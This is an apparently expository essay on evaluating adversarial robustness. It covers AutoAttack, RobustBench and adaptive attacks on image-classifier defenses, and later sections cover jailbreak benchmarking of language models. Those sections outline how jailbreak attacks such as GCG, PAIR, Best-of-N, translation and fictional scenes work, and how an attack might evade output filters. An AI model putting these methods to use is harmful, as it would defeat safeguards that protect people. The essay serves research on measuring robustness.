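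- **Classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input.** One such defense, Defense-GAN, searches for the closest image that a generative model can produce and classifies that image instead. Computing a gradient through the whole search is very difficult or very expensive, so testers usually have to write a special loss function for the defense.

AutoAttack is therefore reliable on RobustBench partly because the benchmark excludes models that AutoAttack would evaluate less accurately. Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, acknowledge this in the project's documentation. They argue that researchers can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, but only if they restrict which models they consider.

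AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench comes from models without randomness. If a researcher adds random noise to a classifier, runs AutoAttack, and reports 70% robust accuracy, that record gives little reason to trust the number. AutoAttack's software now warns users when a model appears to break one of the three rules, but a published paper may not mention the warning.

The exclusions also shut out whole families of defenses, including any that work, and Croce and colleagues admit that this could discourage research on them. According to the RobustBench website, such defenses often only make gradient-based attacks harder, except for those with provable guarantees. Some of the best-known guarantees depend on randomness, so the leaderboard excludes a type of defense that its maintainers take seriously.

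The RobustBench team decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every model. Given how many defenses of these kinds had failed, this was probably the right choice for a leaderboard. The team also said it would lift the restrictions once someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded models. All three restrictions were still in the project's documentation in 2025.

### The warning flag

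A model can satisfy all three rules and still mislead AutoAttack. The k-Winners-Take-All defense by Xiao and colleagues has nonzero gradients, gives the same output every time, and runs no optimization loop, but its gradients are misleading.

AutoAttack had lowered this model's robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.50%, and more than 10 points of that reduction came from Square Attack. A black-box attack like Square Attack shouldn't find many adversarial examples that white-box attacks have missed. The other three attacks had probably relied on misleading gradients, so there might be more adversarial examples to find.

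Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They call this a simple adaptive attack. It required almost no knowledge of the defense, since they only gave a larger attack budget to an algorithm that was already succeeding. A different evaluation, mentioned in a note on the RobustBench leaderboard, reduced the accuracy of another model with the same type of defense to 0.16%.

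This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack. The software now flags a result when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, or more than 20 additional images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. The threshold can be this low because Square Attack normally fools an ordinary adversarially trained model on almost no additional images. The leaderboard marks flagged results as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks and invite others to do the same.

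In 2021 only Xiao and colleagues' model had a flag. The leaderboard has since flagged another model, which adds a neural ODE block to an existing robust classifier. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%, but adversarial examples made on the original classifier lowered it to 64.20%.

The flag catches defenses that fool gradient-based attacks but not random search. It misses defenses that defeat both, because it only compares their results. An evaluator who sees no flag may therefore still need to design an adaptive attack.

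### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues is first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Its designers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The best model in 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model from 2017 is now 79th with 44.04%, and the leaderboard lists no attack that does better against it than AutoAttack.

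On ImageNet, the project's documentation puts a model called MIMIR Swin-L first with 59.68%, just ahead of one by Liu and colleagues with 59.56%.

Ranking models by the AutoAttack column alone would give different winners. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced a method that suppresses small variations in the features computed by an already trained robust model. The method set new records under AutoAttack on all three datasets, but later attacks removed the advantage, as these robust accuracy percentages show.

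| Dataset | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

According to the RobustBench leaderboards, the lower figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation of the new component. The same kind of repair broke thermometer encoding in 2018. The flag didn't reveal the problem, so Square Attack can't have found much that the gradient-based attacks had missed. The column for the best known result corrected the ranking because someone had studied the defense.

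Researchers still rely heavily on both AutoAttack and RobustBench. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defense, says AutoAttack is widely considered the most reliable test. *Frame the adversary* (2026), which proposes an attack, compares it with AutoAttack on robust models from RobustBench. These papers have quite different aims, though they don't show what share of all papers use AutoAttack.

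The shared models also let researchers check one test against another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with both AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD. On the 11 with the lowest accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack left accuracy between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower than PGD did. Of these 11, a model by Chen and colleagues scored higher than one by Debenedetti and colleagues under PGD, 48.4% to 46.0%, but lower under AutoAttack, 42.4% to 43.1%. The AutoAttack gap is only seven images out of 1,000, but RobustBench ranks the two models in the same order on its larger set of 5,000.

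Shared scores can also show how much a shortcut changes results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a lighter version of AutoAttack to save time, and its figures for the leaderboard models in its comparisons are about half a point higher than the official ones.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024, so first place there now means first among models published up to 2024. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the project's code in March 2025 and a package release that April. The maintainers had not archived the project as of September 2025, so they may still accept new models.

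Croce and colleagues wrote that a leaderboard is only useful if it reflects the latest advances, and they criticized RobustML for no longer doing so. RobustBench now has the same problem as a guide to the best current defense, but it is in a better position than RobustML because anyone can still run its test on a new model and compare the result with the old ones.

### What the robust models give up

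RobustBench lists every model's accuracy on unaltered images but ranks only by robustness, so readers can easily overlook how much a defense reduces that accuracy. Bunzel calculated this reduction for 186 models in four of the rankings by comparing them with classifiers not trained to resist attacks.

On unaltered images, the robust models are on average between 7.7 and 29.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, depending on the ranking. The gap is widest on CIFAR-100, where robust models average 66.6% and the best ordinary one reaches 96.1%. Even on CIFAR-10, where the gap is much smaller, the current leader gets 6.3% of unaltered images wrong, about 13 times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

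Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers often have better architectures or more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, which reduced the average gap to between 3.5 and 17.5 points. For about half of the models, there was no published result for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. With exact matches only, the fairest comparison available, the average gap was still substantial, at 4.0 to 14.0 points.

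RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one ordinary model, although Bunzel says RobustBench provides none for comparison. The model is in last place, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leader is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images. But the ordinary model is a much smaller network and falls well short of what ordinary training can achieve, so the comparison understates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust.

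Bunzel also measures robustness by the AutoAttack column. *VanillaBench* therefore names MeanSparse models as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 75.28% and 62.12%, more than a year after RobustBench had lowered both figures. The mistake barely changes the calculated loss of accuracy on unaltered images, because the true leaders score almost the same on them.

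## When did AutoAttack give the wrong answer?

MeanSparse lost its records on RobustBench because someone adapted an attack to it. Critics of automatic testing had expected such cases since 2020, when Croce and Hein published AutoAttack. That year, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their example was AutoAttack, which had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely.

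The two papers disagree less than they seem to. AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, so a defense whose accuracy it reduces to zero has failed and needs no further study. Tramèr and colleagues asked what it would take to trust a defense that passes. They argue, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any given attack someone can build a defense that stops that attack without being robust. Passing a fixed test is therefore never enough to show that a defense is robust, but it can still be a requirement. The practical disagreement is about emphasis, since Tramèr and colleagues want papers to focus on adaptive attacks and move all other results to an appendix, while Croce and Hein want an automatic score in every standard evaluation.

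AutoAttack sometimes did better than attacks designed by hand. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues' best attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 32%. AutoAttack's variant for randomized models reduced it to 26.3%, though perhaps on a slightly different copy of the model. Without adversarial training, the handmade attack did better, leaving 15% accuracy compared with AutoAttack's 18.2%.

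Some of the thirteen evaluations had also failed because of problems that AutoAttack was built to fix. The evaluation of one defense, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, used only ten small steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Breaking other defenses depended on an idea specific to each one.

### Three breaks that needed an idea

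AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' k-Winners-Take-All model to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around single images of a similar model and saw a series of plateaus. Each gradient described only its own plateau, so at every step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image to find the overall slope. After 100 steps, their attack had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

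That attack needs about two million gradient computations per image, compared with roughly 1,900 for AutoAttack. A general test could not reasonably run that many on every model, and nearly all of them would be wasted on an ordinary classifier. Someone first had to see the plateaus to know that the extra computation was worthwhile.

Another of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and rejecting the image if the classifier's logits change in a suspicious way. This method catches existing attacks easily. PGD pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the classifier becomes abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. The paper reports detecting 71.4% of attacks.

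Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary one. The classifier was then about as confident as it would be on a normal photograph. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to a defense like this because it counts any wrong label as a success, even if a detector would reject the image. Its components also tend to produce examples that the detector catches.

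The hardest case to spot was a defense by Yin and colleagues that trains one detector per class. After a classifier chooses a class, the detector for that class must accept the image. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defense to survive. The gradients were usable, and the designers had written their own adaptive attack. But once that attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, although only the detector for the chosen class mattered. The attack could therefore improve its loss without getting closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score, which cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

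Attacks like these take expertise but little time. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, recorded every keystroke of a successful attack on another detector. The attack took two and a half hours from first opening the code, and Carlini reports that the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long. Its first version used the same formula as the designers' own adaptive attack, which had failed, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed. People can therefore get an adaptive attack wrong even with the right idea, which is a fair argument for automating what can be automated.

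### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other small distortions, and feeds the copies together into a single network. It then takes predictions from several of the network's intermediate layers as well as the final one.

A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that more confident layers don't count for more. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is its third-highest resulting value, so one or two fooled layers shouldn't decide the result.

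The defense's designers reported over 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack, they reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The 72% figure is close to the best on RobustBench, and the defense did not need adversarial training. When an attack started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", it produced an image with the features of a cat. Robust models often behave this way, so the result suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

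Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defense again in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The team included Tramèr and Carlini as well as both designers of AutoAttack, who had been on the other side of the 2020 argument. The team trained models with the defense's published code, and AutoAttack gave much the same results as the defense's designers had published for that code.

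They then plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, which stop a gradient-based search almost at once. Most of the spikes disappeared when they switched off the randomness. CrossMax also masked the gradients. A simple check would have revealed the problem without a theory of its cause. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image must have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The designers' attack passed this check only 60% of the time.

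Zhang and colleagues built their own attack in stages. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy of the model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
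| Adapted version of Auto-PGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Better of the last two on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps handled the randomness better. On CIFAR-10, the most useful single change was to replace CrossMax with a simple average, find adversarial examples for that easier model, and use them against the real one. With the same help, Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, was nearly as good as the handmade attack. Its search algorithm was adequate, but it had to be run on a version of the model with usable gradients.

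These figures come from only 100 images and vary by two or three points between runs, but this uncertainty is small compared with AutoAttack's errors of 51 points on one dataset and 34 on the other.

The first version of this evaluation was itself wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes grew to ten times the limit. Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results.

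A bug like this makes a defense look weaker than it is, which a weak attack can't do. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the adversarial examples obey the threat model, so someone has to check that they do. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and testing them with a separate script. Such a bug is more likely to be found in AutoAttack than in a custom attack, because many people have run AutoAttack's code and a custom attack may only ever have one user.

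### Defenses that compute at test time

RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input, and a study of nine such defenses suggests that it was right to. Some of the nine clean up each image before classifying it, and others adjust the model to each image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found that the published robust accuracies of all nine were too high. One fell from 69.71% to 33.7%, and another from 51.02% to 3.7%. The second defense took 518 times as long to classify an image as the same classifier without it.

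Croce and colleagues also measured each classifier with its defense removed. Four of the defenses made a robust classifier worse, and one made no difference. The other four added some robustness to classifiers that had little or none, but the robustness of these classifiers never exceeded 34%.

Several of the designers got misleading results from AutoAttack because of a default setting in its software. A common shortcut was to create adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and then test them on the defended one. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so if the undefended classifier is already robust, most of the supposed adversarial examples are unaltered images. On a defense that adds a neural ODE layer to a robust classifier, accuracy was 60.9% on examples from AutoAttack. It fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD to maximize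 the undefended classifier's loss on every image, even where that did not fool the classifier. The classifier without the extra layer had 53.9% accuracy.

A defense by Alfarra and colleagues shows a more basic problem. It nudges each image in whatever direction makes the classifier more confident of its current answer. This leaves the classifier's decisions almost entirely unchanged, so it can't make the classifier more robust. But it makes the classifier highly confident nearly everywhere, which causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square Attack. A defense like this could easily escape RobustBench's warning flag, which appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. Alfarra and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that looks only at the final label, and measured 66.6% both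 with and without the defense.

The best attack differed from one defense to the next, but Croce and colleagues built nearly all of these attacks from known parts. A program might therefore be able to assemble such attacks automatically.

### Can a program build a better test?

Some attempts search for a better fixed combination of attacks. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced a method that looks for effective chains, in which each attack starts from the image that the last one produced. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, run the attacks separately, as AutoAttack does, but let a program called AutoAE choose them. At each step, AutoAE adds the attack and number of iterations that fool the most additional images per iteration spent:

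gain = [ Q(ensemble + new attack) − Q(ensemble) ] / t

Here Q is the share of images that the ensemble fools, and t is the number of iterations for the new attack. Liu, Peng and Tang proved that the resulting ensemble fools at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same total number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the model on which AutoAE built the ensemble and the attacks it could choose from.

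They built their ensembles on two older models and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. For 29 of these, they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. On the main CIFAR-10 ranking, though, AutoAE beat AutoAttack by less than 0.1 points on 17 of 20 models and by 0.46 at most. In the same comparison, the chains from *Composite Adversarial Attacks* gained at most 0.15 points on CIFAR-10. All 45 models were deterministic, and most of the top ones had usable gradients, so a better combination of attacks had little room to improve on AutoAttack.

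*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) had more success by letting the program alter the model as well as the attack. Its tool, A³, first tries removing each layer or using a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It then searches over algorithms, loss functions and settings, trying many candidates on a few images and retesting the best quarter on twice as many images. On 10 of 24 defenses, A³ found between 3.0% and 50.8% additional adversarial examples compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better.

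This counts against the strongest reading of "cannot be automated". Tramèr and colleagues had observed that all thirteen of their breaks used known techniques, and a program can try known techniques faster than a person can. But people wrote A³'s list of options after studying earlier breaks, and the list includes the trick of matching another image's logits, which had defeated *The Odds are Odd*. A³ can remove a layer only if its input and output have the same size. CrossMax turns several sets of scores into one, so the tool might not have found the replacement that exposed Ensemble everything everywhere. Yao and colleagues say they automated only part of the work, and in 2021 they thought inventing truly new attacks was beyond automatic methods.

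### Have defenses overfitted to AutoAttack?

AutoAttack might have become less accurate over years of use, even if nobody cheated, because of how people choose defenses. If a designer tries twenty variants of an idea and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score, that variant may be the most robust, or it may be the one that AutoAttack is worst at attacking.

There is little sign that AutoAttack gave the wrong answer for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. AutoAE's attack ensembles lowered the scores of the leading models of early 2022 by no more than half a point. The drop should have been larger if those scores had depended heavily on AutoAttack's blind spots. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the ensembles reused both versions of Auto-PGD and might have the same blind spots.

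MeanSparse is a more worrying case. It loses two to three points under adapted attacks, which could be due to overfitting to AutoAttack or to gradient masking, which AutoAttack has always handled badly. The much larger error on Ensemble everything everywhere has the same two possible explanations. AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All by about 18 points, judging by the similar model that Tramèr and colleagues broke. That defense was designed before AutoAttack came out, so overfitting to AutoAttack can't explain the error.

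A proper test would compare AutoAttack's errors on defenses from before and after it became the norm, using equally careful adaptive attacks on both groups. The known breaks are a poor substitute because experts usually attack defenses that make surprising claims or already look suspicious. These cases therefore probably exaggerate how often AutoAttack is badly wrong. An error of two or three points on an unremarkable defense could easily go unnoticed, because few people would look for it.

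## Why is a jailbreak harder to standardize than an adversarial image?

AutoAttack is most reliable on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, which are convenient to test for five reasons that don't apply to a typical chatbot. The attacker is limited to a small set of inputs, every image has a known correct label, the gradients are usually smooth, there is only one network to attack, and each attack takes seconds.

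### No limit on the input

Attacks on images are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255, which leaves a small region to search. The limit also keeps the correct label fixed, since a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the dog with a cat, and the correct label would change.

An adversarial image usually has to stay close to the original image. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user writes, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to. Attackers can add gibberish, give the model a role to play, or lead up to the request over a long conversation. Under some threat models, they can even retrain the model, which would make attacking an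 image classifier trivial.

A failed attack on a chatbot therefore rules out very little. If a search for gibberish suffixes finds nothing, the tester has learned almost nothing about whether role-play would work. It is also unclear which successes should count. A model asked to repeat a harmful text may do so, but Rando and colleagues note that this reveals no meaningful new weakness.

### A judge instead of a label

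A program can score an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the response does what the attacker asked. Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the response lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Most researchers now use a judge, usually another language model, and the benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench each supply their own.

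Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they may define success differently. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), malicious code counts as a success even if it has bugs, because the aim is to measure the model's safeguards, not its skill. StrongREJECT, another common set of scoring rules, rates how specific and convincing a response is. Human judgment doesn't fully settle the matter either. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

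### Searching through text

PGD changes pixels slightly, which isn't possible with text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only replace one token with another.

The best-known gradient-based attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works around the problem. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and tries to minimize this loss:

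L = −log P(t | x)

Here x is the request with the added tokens, t is an opening in which the model agrees to help, and P is the probability that the model gives to that opening. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacements might lower the loss. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. GCG therefore runs the model on a batch of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposes a jailbreak defense, gives the usual setting as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 candidates per request.

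Attacks like GCG spend most of their computation on trial and error. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks by the computation they use, ran GCG with only 128 candidates per step, and testing them still took up most of the computation on large models. Changing the assumed amount of computation needed for the gradient altered the total by only 1%. Rando and colleagues describe searches of this kind as extremely inefficient and close to random.

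GCG's loss is also only a proxy for what the attacker wants. AutoAttack's DLR loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. A low GCG loss means the model will probably begin with the chosen words, but it may still refuse or write nonsense after them.

AutoAttack's warning flag would also be of little use here, because black-box attacks on language models often beat gradient-based ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested Orca 2 7B with GCG and with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. GCG succeeded 46.0% of the time and PAIR 57.3%, although PAIR has access only to text.

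The gap was much larger on R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG. GCG's success rate was 5.5% on R2D2, compared with 69.5% on a similar model without this training. The training hardly affected TAP, a method related to PAIR, which succeeded 60.8% of the time on R2D2 and 66.5% on the other model.

### Filters and silent updates

A commercial chatbot is often a pipeline of several models. One filter may check the user's message, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. A successful attack has to get past all of them. For example, it might get the main model to encode its answer so that the output filter doesn't recognize it.

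Mazeika and colleagues left filters and similar defenses out of their main comparison. They explain that testing such a defense properly requires an attack designed for it, while a ready-made set of attacks is more informative about a model's own training. Detectors such as *The Odds are Odd* posed the same problem for AutoAttack. RobustBench excludes some defenses for similar reasons, and its rules would exclude most chatbots, because their replies vary at random and no useful gradient passes through a filter's decision to block.

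An output filter can also distort the score if it resembles the judge and so makes the same mistakes. The filter blocks nearly everything that the judge would label harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defense could get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful responses that the judge can't detect.

Tests of commercial systems are also hard to repeat. Anyone can rerun AutoAttack on a model from RobustBench and know that the model hasn't changed. But companies often update their chatbots without notice, so a jailbreak that worked in March may fail in April for reasons outsiders can't determine.

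### The cost of one attack

Based on RobustBench's timing, AutoAttack takes about four seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to produce one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, HarmBench's 400 text-only requests would take more than five days for one model. *SmoothLLM* reports about two hours per request on the hardware used for that paper.

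Because GCG takes a lot of compute, researchers are tempted to shorten it, as some do with AutoAttack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for 250 steps, half the usual number.

Researchers also can't easily give different attacks the same budget. A PAIR attempt uses a second language model, and a GCG step uses gradients and hundreds of candidates, so equal numbers of queries can mean very different amounts of computation. Query counts may also omit some of the work. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that one attack needed an average of only two queries per request on the Vicuna model, but that figure excludes the queries used to prepare the attack's reusable parts.

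### Many attempts and an unreliable judge

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 512 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^512, or about 99.4%. A researcher who tries each request once would therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%, while one who tries each request 512 times and counts any success would report about 99.4% for the same attack on the same model.

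Now suppose the model never complies, but the judge mistakes 1% of its responses for successes. If these errors are independent, the same formula applies, and the researcher who tries 512 times again reports 99.4%. This model would therefore get the same score as one that almost always complies within 512 tries.

Judge errors undermine AutoAttack's rule that one success is enough. On images, adding a useless fifth attack would leave the result unchanged, because the label settles whether an attack worked. In a jailbreak test, a useless attack can raise the reported ASR, because it gives the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. The rate is then no longer a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. The judge may also miss real successes, so without further checks nobody knows whether the rate is too high or too low.

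Human checking would help. In the example, the judge wrongly flags about five of the 512 responses to each request, and a person could read those five. Requiring more than one flagged response would not be enough, because even with a minimum of three, the model that never complies would fail on about 88% of requests.

In practice, attempts are not fully independent. If all of the judge's mistakes concern the same 1% of requests, then 512 attempts produce a false ASR of 1% instead of the 99.4% calculated by assuming independence. Real successes are not independent either, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. The formula shows how large the problem could become, but it can't be used to correct a published result.

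Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When they made each request once, all three of their scoring methods gave the model 0%. They then made each request 100 times at a standard level of randomness. Counting every request with at least one response that lacked a refusal phrase gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model following StrongREJECT's rules gave 50%. An informal reading of the responses suggested about 42%.

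The repeated attempts therefore uncovered many apparently real failures along with many false ones. An attack that gets 100 attempts should be compared with the plain request repeated 100 times. Otherwise, its measured success will include what repetition alone can do. HarmBench avoids the issue by always taking the model's most likely next token, which makes the response repeatable. This makes comparisons easier but hides failures that ordinary users could run into by asking again.

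Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request in a fictional scene with one that repeatedly rewords it. Rewording won by 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the fictional attack had one attempt. The fictional attack won by 66% to 16% when it had five attempts and rewording had one search of up to five rounds. The second comparison also gave rewording fewer starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

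### How bad are the judges?

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment used eight attacks on three small models. This table gives the average ASR for some of them, in percent.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
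| Fictional scene | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| None | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two scoring methods and last under the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers examined only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. The classifier counted no successes for the fictional attack, so it was not simply more lenient than the language model.

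These results show that the choice of judge matters, but they don't show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels and didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Some of the attacks also used the same language model that later scored them.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two existing datasets. The first has 400 responses, including refusals. The second has 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labeled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. HarmBench's classifier agreed on 88.3% of the first.

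When few attacks succeed, a judge with high overall agreement can still be wrong about many of the responses it calls successful. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the second dataset correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it called successful were. Even JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses in that dataset. At that rate, if errors were independent, ten failed attempts at a request would produce at least one false success about a third of the time. The error rate would probably be lower on outright refusals, which the dataset excludes.

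Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model, so the figures compare their methods and may not match the released versions' performance. JADES's designers also created the first dataset, which could have favored their judge. But JADES also did best on the second dataset, which came from the designers of a competing judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much bleaker results. Its researchers attacked four models with 100 HarmBench requests, using plain repeated requests, GCG, a judge-guided version of GCG, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which makes many random changes to a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. People then labeled 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. A wrong answer could still count as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply.

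Four common judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a positive verdict didn't solve the problem, and neither did combining the judges, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

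The same classifier scored 88% in one study and about 50% in another. An important difference is that the second study, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected labels only for responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals and kept the responses most likely to mislead a judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages the other way around, but its statement that ratings became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale supports the counts. The score of about 50% applies to these filtered responses, not to all responses.

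An attack's reported success depends on which responses the judge flags as harmful. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a rare judging error could occur many times. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful. This correction is rough and may go too far. A request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one, so the paper recommends collecting several before declaring an attack successful.

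### What does a simpler problem leave out?

Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and evaluate than adversarial images. They fear another decade without meaningful progress, and note that even robustness to small changes in images, which they call a toy problem, remains largely unsolved.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame much of the lost decade on researchers who tried to improve target metrics without rigorous, standardized evaluation. They propose working on narrower problems, with simpler datasets and substitute goals that are easier to measure.

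This is only partly a reply to Rando and colleagues, who also recommend formal, well-defined problems for research aimed at scientific understanding. They still value vaguer work when it demonstrates a clear and immediate danger in a real system. The two papers mostly agree about how to measure progress, but measurable progress on a narrow problem may be weak evidence of a chatbot's safety.

Vision research offers some support for narrowing the test. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes to each pixel within 8/255, but the limit made claims about defenses precise enough to refute. Anyone who can change an image freely can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails the narrow test isn't robust in general either. A jailbreak test could similarly let the attacker add only a fixed number of tokens, for example, and a model that failed would also be vulnerable to attackers with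 more freedom.

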